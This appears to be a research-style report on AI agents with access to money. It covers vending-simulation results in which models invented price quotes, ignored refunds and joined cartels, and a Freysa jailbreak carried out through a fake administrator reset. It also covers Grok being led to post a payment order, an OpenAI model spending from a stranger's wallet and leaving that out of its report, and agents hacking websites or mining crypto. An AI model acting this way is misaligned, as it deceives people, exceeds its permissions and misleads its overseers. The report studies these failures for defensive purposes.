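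In another run, the model took prices it had agreed to pay, cut them by about 21% and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted months. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, told one supplier that another sold it Coke for $2.45 when the real price was $2.55. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to remove from sale.

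A small business owner could easily write the same prompt. A real supplier who lowered a price because of an invented quote would lose money, and the owner might be liable for what the agent wrote. Some people would still call inventing a quote ordinary haggling, because bluffing is allowed in many games, and a prompt that mentions only the final score, in a world full of dishonest suppliers, looks a lot like a game.

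### Refunds that never arrived

The sum in the refund example comes from a run with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. According to Inc., the model offered a customer $3.50 and then reconsidered. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't.

Claude Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 over six arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty.

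The models could report problems to the company's management, but every report got the same automatic reply that somebody might or might not act on it, and nobody ever did. Testing this channel would show a model that complaints had no effect. TechRepublic compares this to real companies where the official process for escalating problems doesn't work in practice.

The savings were also small. If both totals cover the same six runs, Opus 5 saved about $108 a run compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Final balances in the arena were typically in the thousands of dollars, at least in the games Andon Labs reported in September. An owner would not think saving $108 was worth complaints, bad reviews and perhaps a lawsuit.

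### Price cartels

In the arena, Opus 4.6 got its rivals to coordinate on pricing, and bottled water rose to $3. Agreements between sellers to keep prices high break competition law in most countries. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied months later that it had done so, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to a rival that had run short.

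Later Claude models differed a lot in this respect. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies or attempts to gain power over competitors in Opus 4.8's runs, but the model joined cartels. In one case it considered whether anyone would report it for colluding, decided that the simulation's rules allowed collusion, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

Andon Labs saw a partial return to the earlier behaviour in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In the company's internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which would give it more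 opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later made similar proposals. It also broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Breaking a pricing truce is dishonest towards the rival but can benefit customers, so this count is better evidence of whether other businesses could trust the agent than of whether it overcharged the public.

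Then Opus 5.5, given the same kind of business, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

### Was the dishonesty worth it?

The results from Andon Labs don't show that the most successful models were the most dishonest. Such a pattern would strengthen the argument about open-ended goals. The balances below are averages over five or six solo runs, while some of the conduct was observed in the arena.

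| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refunds, joined cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and power-seeking |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
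| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid $655 in refunds in the arena |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied about refunds, joined cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited real prices, never accepted a cartel |

The highest earner was honest by Andon Labs' standard. Dishonest models also did well, and a single false quote could pay off immediately, as it did with the soda. But finding good suppliers and keeping the machine stocked evidently matter more than cheating. Andon Labs writes that the best models use their tools steadily all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or changing suppliers.

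None of these models came close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. GPT-6 Astra earned a quarter of that. It was honest, but a much better optimiser might not be, because a model that had already found all the legitimate gains might have more reason to look for illegitimate ones.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 supports the objection that training matters. Both had the same commercial aim, but Opus 5 joined cartels in every game and Opus 5.5 never did, which means the difference was in the models. Opus 5.5 still invented prices, though, so learning to avoid one kind of misconduct didn't make it honest in general.

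The models' stated reasons also differ. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it wrote that colluding was risky and probably against the rules. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that gives the first reason may be more likely to cheat once the risk is gone than one that gives the second. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour, so this difference is only suggestive.

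Fable 5's behaviour is harder to explain either way. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run proposed it under the name of market stabilisation. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect rather than what does the most harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

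### Models that know it's a test

A model that recognises it is in a simulation has less reason to care about the people in it. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip paying a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". Some of the misconduct in Vending-Bench might therefore disappear when the agent deals with real people.

Recognising the test can also make a model behave better than it would elsewhere, or just make it worse at business. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in November 2026, described the results for Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. The model recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions, and it suspected the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, so it didn't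 get wholesale prices.

Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told Sky News in February 2026 (*Claude Opus 4.6*) that models are good at recognizing when they are being trained or tested. He thought the models the public uses were less likely to lie in similar ways because they have been through the last stages of alignment training. Andon Labs later published its examples of Opus 5.5 lying two days after Anthropic released the model, which makes his point less reassuring, although the lies took place in a simulation.

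### Honest agents that lose the money

An owner can lose as much to an incompetent agent as to a dishonest one. The monitoring in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) therefore separates how well agents perform the task from whether they act in ways nobody intended, such as deceiving customers or seeking power.

Opus 4.8 was the most honest Claude model that Andon Labs had tested since Opus 4.6, but it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it spent more than $9,000 on a supplier's "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its machine mostly empty. In the arena it charged much more for a Coke than its rivals did, called this premium positioning and kept the price even when sales stopped.

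Opus 4.8 did much better on a lower reasoning setting than on the maximum. At the maximum, it wrote so much that it filled its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, more than twice as often. The software then had to compress the record of what had happened so far, and Andon Labs suspects that the model lost important details this way.

OpenAI's older GPT-5.1 was also too trusting. According to Futurism, it paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also paid $2.40 for cans of soda.

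These are honest mistakes, but they would still let a dishonest supplier take the owner's money. Training a model to trust people less might reduce these mistakes. Nothing in the results suggests that the model also has to lie, since GPT-6 Astra managed without lying.

### Shops and trading accounts with real money

Agents running real shops have caused more trouble by being too generous than by being greedy. For Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a Claude model called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money in the first phase. Employees talked it into giving discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

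For the second phase, Anthropic added another agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Seymour required Claudius to get approval for every financial decision and to sell at a margin of at least 50%. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many and tripled the number of refunds. Both agents were trained to be helpful, and they apparently agreed with each other too easily for Seymour to restrain Claudius.

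In December 2025, Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar arrangement in the newspaper's offices. One agent ran a kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000. Futurism reports that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in financial ruin.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had also used six models to run seven vending machines for more than 500 people. Sales totaled more than $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, before costs.

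All these trials took place before the release of Opus 4.6, and the worst conduct in Vending-Bench came from that model and later ones, so the trials do not show whether agents behave better with real customers than with simulated ones. Real customers can also complain to an engineer in the same building, which is a more effective penalty than an automatic email. A fair comparison would give the same model the same goal in a real shop and a simulated one.

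Trading contests with real money have mainly tested how well models trade. In Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of a coin. Traders can buy these contracts with borrowed money, which enlarges both gains and losses. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model made a small profit. The other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60%.

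Each model had one account for a little over two weeks, so luck could easily have decided the ranking, and newer models have since replaced those in the contest. More importantly, the models could only choose trades and had no customers to cheat or suppliers to deceive, so a contest like this can't show whether a profit goal makes an agent dishonest. It does show how quickly an agent with a real account can lose most of its money while doing what its owner asked.

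### What a narrower instruction would change

A *bounded* instruction states how much the agent should earn, by when, by what means and when it must stop. For example, a user might ask an agent to raise 200 euros by 30 November by selling ten listed items on one website, describing them truthfully and paying any refunds due. The agent should stop when it has raised the 200 euros or has spent 20 euros on fees.

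| Part of the instruction | What it takes away | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A sum | Any reason to earn more than 200 euros | A reason to cheat while the agent is short of the sum |
| A deadline | Plans that need more time | Pressure as the date approaches |
| Permitted means | Other ways of making money, including false claims | Whatever the user forgot to rule out |
| A stopping point | Further activity after success or a set loss | Harm done before the agent reaches it |

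The target sum and the deadline can temporarily make cheating more attractive. Suppose the agent has 202 euros on the last day and owes a customer a refund of 3.50. Paying it would leave the agent with 198.50, below its target, so an agent that cared only about the target would have a reason not to pay. If it had 210 euros, it could pay the refund and still meet the target. A fixed sum makes an agent less likely to seek ever more money, but only the rule about refunds requires it to be honest.

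Vending-Bench supports this. Its agents had a starting sum, a one-year deadline and a single machine to manage, and many still lied. The prompt sets no limit on the means and no amount that counts as enough. TechRepublic recommends that real agents' instructions forbid false claims to suppliers, price coordination and refusal of valid refunds. It also recommends that a person review price changes and refund denials above a set value.

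Some evidence suggests that rules about conduct help. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how models treat AI agents they manage, an explicit instruction not to coerce those agents reduced the worst escalation in every model tested, according to TechRepublic. In the insider-trading study, instructions that discouraged illegal trades made GPT-4 less likely to place one. Project Vend gave far fewer discounts once it had margin rules, although Anthropic added a second agent at the same time. The many exceptions to those rules show how much an agent can soften a written rule.

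But none of these experiments gave the same model the same business twice, once with an open-ended goal and once with a bounded one. Andon Labs' simulation would suit such a test well. Researchers could keep the suppliers, the customers and the $500 the same, change only the instruction, and count the false quotes and unpaid refunds in each version. They would also need some versions in which lying was profitable and went unpunished, because a rule gives the agent's owner very little protection if the agent follows it only when cheating is unprofitable.

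## What has gone wrong when agents could reach money?

Agents have also lost or misused money outside simulations. The best-known cases involved cryptocurrency, and the tokens in these five had real value. Sometimes an outsider tricked the agent or broke into its controls, and sometimes the agent made a mistake or decided by itself to spend someone else's money.

| Case | How money could leave | Amount | What came back | Reported cause |
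|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa, November 2024 | The model could release a prize pool | $47,316 | Nothing, as the winner kept it | A player persuaded the model |
| AIXBT, March 2025 | The agent's posts could trigger transfers from its wallet | About $106,000 | Unclear | Someone broke into the control panel |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | The agent could send tokens from its own wallet | About $250,000 on paper | Nothing, as the recipient sold the tokens | The agent's own error |
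| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | Bankr took payment orders from Grok's public posts | About $200,000 | Reportedly some 80% | An attacker got Grok to post an order |
| 14 Bankr wallets, later in May 2026 | Bankr could trade from the wallets | Reports differ | Unclear | Reports differ |

### A break-in and a game of persuasion

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets on X, replied to a stranger's message and sent them 55.5 ether. The agent's maintainer said that the attacker had got into the dashboard that controlled it and queued two replies there. If so, the attacker didn't have to trick the model, although the exchange looked like prompt injection from outside.

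The explanation comes from the party with access to the logs, which also has a stake in the matter. If the explanation is correct, even a model that resisted every prompt injection would have lost the same money, because the order came through a channel that the software trusted. Better login security on the dashboard might have prevented the theft.

AgentRisk (2026), an online register of agent incidents, describes Freysa, a game in which players tried to persuade an agent to transfer a pool of cryptocurrency it controlled. The agent had instructions never to do so. The 195 players paid between $10 and $4,500 per message.

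The first 481 messages failed. The winner then claimed to be an administrator resetting the agent's instructions, and told it that the function for sending money out was for approving money coming in. When the winner offered a fake $100 donation, the agent called the function to accept it, which released the entire pool.

One success in 482 attempts emptied the pool. An agent with a single pot of money can lose all of it in one failure, even if its failure rate, here about 0.2%, would look very good in a developer's report. The players had agreed to the risk, so Freysa isn't a theft, but it is a useful case because there is little doubt about the cause. Only an instruction stopped the agent from paying, and AgentRisk points out that no code enforced it.

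### Grok wrote a reply and Bankr paid

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on X. Bankr is a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions when people request them in a post. In May 2026 an attacker got Grok to publish a reply that Bankr read as a payment order. Bankr sent tokens worth about $200,000 from a wallet linked to Grok's account. The attacker reportedly gave back some 80%, which would leave a loss of about $40,000.

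Bankr checked that the post came from Grok's account, but it had no way to check whether anyone at xAI wanted the payment. When a payment order comes from a person's account, that person usually wants the payment, because people rarely post payment orders that a stranger has dictated. But a chatbot that answers anyone routinely repeats, translates or rephrases other people's words.

This makes Grok an unusual kind of confused deputy. Someone who reviewed Grok's tools wouldn't have found one for payments, because Grok only wrote text in public. It could spend money only because another company's software treated that text as an order. To know what a model can do, a developer therefore has to find out who acts on its output, as well as which functions it can call. That is hard when the output is public, since anyone can build a service that reads it.

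The posts and the transfer were public, so outsiders could follow the sequence of events. The value of the transfer is less certain because it depends on when the tokens are priced. The value of the returned share also depends on timing, since four fifths of the tokens might be worth more or less than four fifths of the original sum by the time they come back.

Another breach at Bankr later that month affected 14 wallets. Published accounts disagree about how the attacker got in and how much they took. An attacker might empty a trading wallet by injecting text into the agent, taking over a user's login, or stealing keys from the company. Each would need a different fix, but the transfers on the blockchain could look identical. Without a settled cause, the breach is evidence that money held through such a service can be stolen, but we can learn little from it about language models.

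### A tip that became a fortune on paper

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde lost a large holding of tokens without being attacked. It had its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on X, where a stranger asked it for money. It tried to send a small tip but sent the large holding instead.

AgentRisk has an entry for the same month about an agent, built with OpenClaw, that sent $250,000 instead of $4. The entry doesn't name Lobstar Wilde, but the sums and circumstances match. According to the entry, the software misread the amount, and the wallet accepted the transfer with no spending limit or extra approval. Another published explanation is that the agent had restarted and lost track of its balance.

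The entry's evidence is poor because it links to a general database of AI incidents and a security standard, neither of which is a source for this payment. Its claim about the missing limit is more reliable, since a low limit would have prevented the wallet from sending so much, whatever caused the mistake.

The agent gave away tokens valued at about $250,000, but the recipient reportedly sold them for only about $40,000. These figures can both be right because the larger one is the number of tokens multiplied by their latest price. Few people were buying the token, so such a large sale pushed the price down.

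Many small tokens trade through a *pool*, a smart contract that holds some of the token and some ordinary currency and sets the price from the ratio between them. In the simplest kind, if the pool holds *y* dollars and someone sells tokens with a paper value of *V*, the seller receives

*V* × *y* / (*V* + *y*)

before fees. With *V* = $250,000, a pool that held about $47,600 would pay out $40,000. The seller can never receive more than the pool contains, however many tokens they bring. Lobstar Wilde's token may have traded in several places, so this is only an illustration of how a gap that large could arise.

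The $250,000 is therefore a better measure of the mistake than of the loss, because the agent's owner couldn't have sold the holding for that much at once either. The same caution applies to other losses in thinly traded tokens, since headlines nearly always report them at paper value.

### An OpenAI model spends from a stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model paid for something from a wallet that nobody had given it. The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family and was in internal training. OpenAI published a report on the case in October. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, and The Block give matching accounts of what happened:

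1. OpenAI's prompt asked the model to update a prototype of a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network.
2. Putting a smart contract on Sepolia costs a fee, which the user pays in test ether. The model had no funded wallet.
3. It tried to get free test ether from services for developers, but failed.
4. It wrote a script that worked out wallet addresses from publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a list of words that gives control of a wallet. The script checked 362 addresses and found one with enough test ether.
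5. The model considered whether it had permission to use this wallet and decided that doing so was acceptable.
6. It put the contracts on the network and charged the fees to the wallet.
7. It reported that it had completed the task, but left out whose funds it had spent.

According to The Block, OpenAI's model was free to choose how to do the task, but not to use other people's wallets. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying it "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently".

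The logs also contain the model's written reasoning. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model thought the "funds could be stolen anytime", since the phrase was public, and wrote "We can deploy!" It then considered again whether this was ethical and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". According to Engadget, it also supposed that someone had left the wallet open on purpose, to collect free test ether automatically.

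Test ether has no value outside testing, and the model may well have guessed correctly that the owner didn't care. But it never asked the owner or OpenAI. It could have stopped, reported that it had no funds for the fee, and let a person decide.

OpenAI discovered the payment on 25 September, 91 days after it was made, when it audited earlier runs of its models. Someone relying on the model's own report would not have discovered it. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, which goes a little further than OpenAI's statement that it "did not disclose" where the money came from. An agent may leave something out to conceal it, or because it doesn't consider it worth mentioning. This model had twice questioned whether it was allowed to spend the funds, so it had good reason to think the matter was worth mentioning.

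There is little doubt that the model caused the payment, because OpenAI had records of the model's reasoning and actions. It is less clear why the model made the payment. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, offered a general explanation for such behavior in a September essay about OpenAI's agents, which Forlini quotes. If the program that scores a training run doesn't detect cheating, an agent that cheats still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. A scoring program that only checked whether the contracts were running would therefore reward the wallet payment. OpenAI hasn't said that this happened here, though it says it has since improved how it grades its models' conduct.

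### Mining coins on the researchers' computers

An agent at Alibaba mined cryptocurrency during training, although it had no wallet to spend from. It could run commands on the servers with powerful chips that Alibaba's researchers were using to train it. Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network in return for new coins, so anyone who controls fast computers can make money with them while somebody else pays for the electricity.

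A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected an ordinary break-in or a configuration mistake. They then compared the times of the alerts with the agent's training records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was running code. The agent had also opened a connection to an outside computer, and none of this was part of its tasks.

The match in timing is good evidence that the agent was responsible, but its motive is harder to establish. Mining fits the theory that money is useful for nearly any goal, but an agent that tries many commands during training might also stumble on mining without any plan for the coins. The agent used Alibaba's computing time, which doesn't appear on a bank statement. An agent with access to metered computers can run up a bill even if it can't make payments.

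### OpenAI's agents and a cryptocurrency exchange

In September 2026 the non-profit research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into more websites than the company had disclosed. One target was a cryptocurrency exchange. The agents seemed to be trying to get in and trade, but they failed (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

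Transluce worked from outside, without OpenAI's logs. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that it examined thousands of requests sent to urlquery.net, a web security service. The lab's other cases had nothing to do with money, but they came with more detail:

| Date in 2026 | Target | What the agents wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico's digital library | A photograph | Seven probes for weaknesses, with no sign of success |
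| 28 May | Data USA, a site that pools government data | Education data | 12 attempts to exploit the site, with no sign of success |
| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Data on medicines | Agents went round a block on bots and downloaded a public file from a server not meant for visitors |

The agents began with normal requests and turned to hacking techniques when these failed. Transluce considered the findings important because the agents had ordinary research tasks. An agent might reasonably assume that breaking in is part of a hacking exercise, but not part of looking for a library photograph.

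This response to an obstacle is the worrying part for someone who gives an agent a bank login, because banks deliberately put obstacles in the way of payments, such as codes, limits and blocked transfers. An agent that treats each refusal as a technical problem will look for a way past it. The agents in these cases mostly didn't find one, and a bank's website is probably better defended than a library's. But a customer whose agent keeps probing the bank's website might still lose access to the account.

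Some of these agents may not have been OpenAI's. Nolan writes that Transluce could directly connect the Data USA and Australian health cases to the swarm of agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Mint describes the link only as a set of similarities. Mint also reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some of the activity and is reviewing incidents involving its agents.

OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models on 18 August, but Transluce found similar activity until at least 16 September, and possibly until the 20th. The attempt on the exchange was part of this latest activity. If those agents were OpenAI's, the new controls still hadn't contained them a month later. Transluce also found strong evidence of such behaviour from March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. OpenAI had traced the events before the Hugging Face attack back only to May.

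### How much should the test wallet worry anyone?

OpenAI's report, which The Block quotes, warns that a model may act on its own estimate of the harm when it should have asked the account's owner. Requiring permission is a safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the harm. A model should ask even if it is right that the owner wouldn't miss the money.

An agent can also make mistakes that it can't detect from the information it has during its task. A wallet that looks abandoned may hold money its owner has set aside. A small fee may overdraw an account. The agent in the electricity example might notice that the user's current card has failed, find an old card number in the inbox, and use it to pay the bill. Each step could seem helpful, even if the old card belongs to the user's former partner.

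OpenAI's other disclosures suggest that the wallet case did not happen only because the tokens were worthless. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public code repositories for an exposed API key, a credential that lets a program use a service, found one and used it without authorisation. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented them and presented them as real. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had likewise used another person's access token for a coding task. In all three cases the agent came across a credential that someone had exposed, and treated being able to use it as sufficient reason to do so.

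The model's omission of a line from its final report resembles behavior seen during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of that model wrote summaries of their work so that they could continue it later, and added instructions to conceal mistakes or misconduct from the user. One instruction was to invent missing historical data without saying so. An owner who checks on a payment agent by reading its summaries could miss mistakes or misconduct that the agent conceals.

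There are also reasons not to read too much into the case. The model wrote that the spending was acceptable partly because the tokens had no value. If that was its real reason, it might have left a wallet with real money alone. It also hesitated twice, so its training had evidently given it some regard for permission, though not enough. It was a research model still in training, with access to the live internet. A finished product may have more safeguards, and OpenAI says it now blocks such access during training and evaluation.

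The word "robbed" in the headlines overstates what happened, because nobody lost anything of value. The case is good evidence that a capable model can use an account after recognising that it may not have permission. It is very weak evidence about whether the same model would take a hundred real dollars.

OpenAI could test whether the model's stated reason was sincere by giving it the same task on a simulated network and varying only how much the tokens seem to be worth and how clearly they belong to somebody. If the model stops using strangers' wallets once the tokens seem valuable, the reason was probably sincere, but if it continues, the lack of value was an excuse.

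### Why nobody can calculate a rate from these cases

In mid-October, OpenAI's public tracker listed 19 incidents dating from January to 6 October, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered or disclosed most of the incidents months after they happened. A month with few listed incidents may therefore be one that OpenAI hasn't finished checking.

The 19 cases aren't a representative sample of what OpenAI's agents do, either. According to IT-Online, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is a sensible way to choose cases that other developers can learn from, but it means OpenAI would report the first time a model used a stranger's wallet and might not report later cases. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI itself cautions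 that the published cases don't show how often misalignment occurs.

Other collections have similar limits. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a list compiled by evaluators who test companies' models. They found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, but included only those they found most interesting after a quick review. They also used a language model to search public documents and found another 24 incidents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is more likely to be higher because it had published more about its models' misconduct in the documents searched than because its models behave worse.

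AgentRisk rates 14 of its 18 incidents as critical. This high share reflects what people report, since hardly anyone writes up an agent that overpaid by two euros. Small errors could still cost more in total than large ones.

Differences between payment systems distort the record further, because losses on a public blockchain are easier to see than losses from a bank account. Anyone can see a blockchain transfer, its amount and the receiving address, and people watch well-known wallets closely. When Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens, strangers could look up the transaction. A bank transfer is visible to the customer, the two banks and perhaps the police. Banks rarely publish individual losses, and a customer who has lost money may not want to either.

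The bank may not know that an agent was involved. If a hijacked browser agent pays from a signed-in account, the bank sees its customer's usual browser and a valid session, just as Amazon did in Zenity's test. The bank would then record the payment as ordinary fraud or a customer's mistake. None of the incidents described above involved a bank account or a payment card, but such a case would be unlikely to become public, so this is little evidence that bank accounts are safer.

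Blockchains record that a payment happened, but not why. An injected instruction, a stolen key and an agent's misplaced decimal point can all produce the same entry. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's logs, which usually belong to the company with the most to lose from publishing them. The cause of the breach of 14 Bankr wallets can therefore remain in dispute even though the transfers are public.

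Estimating a rate also requires knowing how many payments went well. Suppose the public knows of ten losses and one loss in 20 becomes public, so about 200 occurred. That is one in 5,000 payments if agents made a million in that time, or one in five million if they made a billion. The ten public cases are compatible with both rates, though most people would accept the second and many would reject the first.

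| Needed for a rate | Who might have it |
|---|---|
| The number of payments agents made | Card networks, wallet services and developers |
| The number that went wrong | Banks and users, if they know that an agent paid |
| The cause of each loss | Whoever holds the agent's logs |
| The share of losses that become public | Nobody at present |

A card network is best placed to fill in the first two rows. In ChatGPT Wallet, for example, the network issues a substitute card number for each purchase, so it could count the agent's purchases separately from the user's own. It could then publish the number that customers disputed, without naming anyone.

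## Can a wrong payment be stopped, reversed or refunded?

A bank may be able to *stop* a wrong payment before the money arrives. After that, someone may *reverse* it by taking the money back from the recipient, or a bank or card company may *refund* the payer from its own funds while the recipient keeps the money. A bank can rarely reverse an instant transfer, but the law sometimes requires it to refund the payer. With most cryptocurrency, nobody is able to reverse a payment or obliged to refund it. In the Bankr and Lobstar Wilde cases, the outcome depended on the recipient. The Bankr attacker returned most of the tokens, while Lobstar Wilde's recipient sold theirs.

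### Cards, transfers and tokens

A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency token whose issuer tries to keep it at the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar, by holding reserves. Stablecoins have their own row in the table because their issuers keep some control over them.

| Payment method | Who can halt it, and for how long | Who can reverse it | Who can identify the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
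| Card | The card's issuer, until it approves the charge, and the shop, until it ships the goods | The issuer, through a chargeback, usually for some months | The bank that handles the shop's card payments |
| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender's bank, until it passes the payment on, often some hours later | Usually nobody without the recipient's agreement, though banks can correct some errors | The recipient's bank |
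| Instant bank transfer | The sender's bank, for a few seconds, or longer if it suspects fraud and holds the payment | Usually nobody without the recipient's agreement, though the recipient's bank may freeze what is left | The recipient's bank |
| Stablecoin | The issuer can often freeze the tokens afterwards, for as long as the recipient holds them | The issuer, if its software lets it confiscate tokens | An exchange that checks identity, if the recipient uses one |
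| Other cryptocurrency | Nobody, once the network has confirmed the transfer | Only the recipient, apart from a very rare rollback of the blockchain | An exchange that checks identity, if the recipient uses one |

A *chargeback* starts when a cardholder disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card. The issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this, for example by proving that it delivered the goods. In the UK, credit card issuers commonly suspend or reverse the disputed amount and stop charging interest on it while they investigate, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* (Coyle, 2026). With a debit card or bank transfer, the money has already left the customer's account, and the customer has to try to get it back.

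Transfers between bank accounts have no built-in chargeback, as The Payments Association's *The rise of agentic AI payments* points out. Banks in the eurozone must complete an instant transfer within ten seconds, and a thief can move the money on just as fast. The recipient's bank knows who holds the account, but that person may be a *money mule*, someone who lends an account to criminals.

The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) describes a recent change that lets firms delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer and they need time to contact the customer. But a bank will only hold a payment that looks suspicious, so the change doesn't help with a wrong payment that looks ordinary, such as 84 euros to an electricity company.

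Agents make wrong payments harder to catch in time because they can pay while their owner is asleep. Suppose an agent is equally likely to pay at any time of day, and its owner checks the account every 24 hours. If the owner has *w* hours to stop a payment, the chance of seeing it in time is *w*/24. That is about 17% for an ordinary transfer that waits four hours and about 0.01% for an instant transfer with a ten-second window. An owner with several months to dispute a card charge will almost always see it in time.

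### Why cryptocurrency might be a special case

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, a position paper revised in 2026, argue that agents with cryptocurrency can cause kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They rely on four properties of blockchains:

- *Sovereignty*: no bank or government sits between payer and recipient with the power to stop a payment or freeze an account.
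- *Immutability*: once the network has accepted a transaction or a smart contract, nobody can alter or delete it.
- *Pseudonymity*: the blockchain shows the addresses that sent and received money, but not who controls them.
- *Trustless transactions*: a smart contract pays automatically when its conditions hold, so the parties don't need to trust each other.

In Marino and Juels's main scenario, someone tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. Similarly open-ended goals led agents to lie and form cartels in the vending simulations. The agent, perhaps because its goals are misaligned, publishes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Marino and Juels use this scenario to illustrate each of their three categories of harm.

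| Category | Definition | In the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | An agent uses the blockchain to do harm that others can't easily stop or undo | Nobody can remove the contract, so it may attract victims even after someone shuts down the agent |
| Anonymity | An agent hides its harmful activity, or the fact that an agent was behind it | Investigators can't trace the contract to the agent or tell how many other agents run similar scams |
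| Automaticity | An agent attracts helpers and suppliers through contracts that guarantee payment | The agent bets on the deaths of politicians and publishes a contract that pays a bounty for killing them |

If nobody can remove a contract that runs a pyramid scheme, the scheme can keep adding victims. Suppose each participant pays $100 and receives $200 from the next two people to join, so one person joins in round one, two in round two and four in round three. If recruitment stops after ten rounds, the 512 people in the last round lose their money, and one more round raises that number to 1,024. Each extra round doubles the number of people who lose money, although they remain about half of all participants.

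Marino and Juels also worry about activity that looks harmless, such as an agent trading cryptocurrency normally to pay for computers that it then uses in a cyberattack. They would therefore treat the mere ability to use cryptocurrency as a *dangerous capability*, a term for skills that suggest a model could cause great harm.

### How well does the argument hold up?

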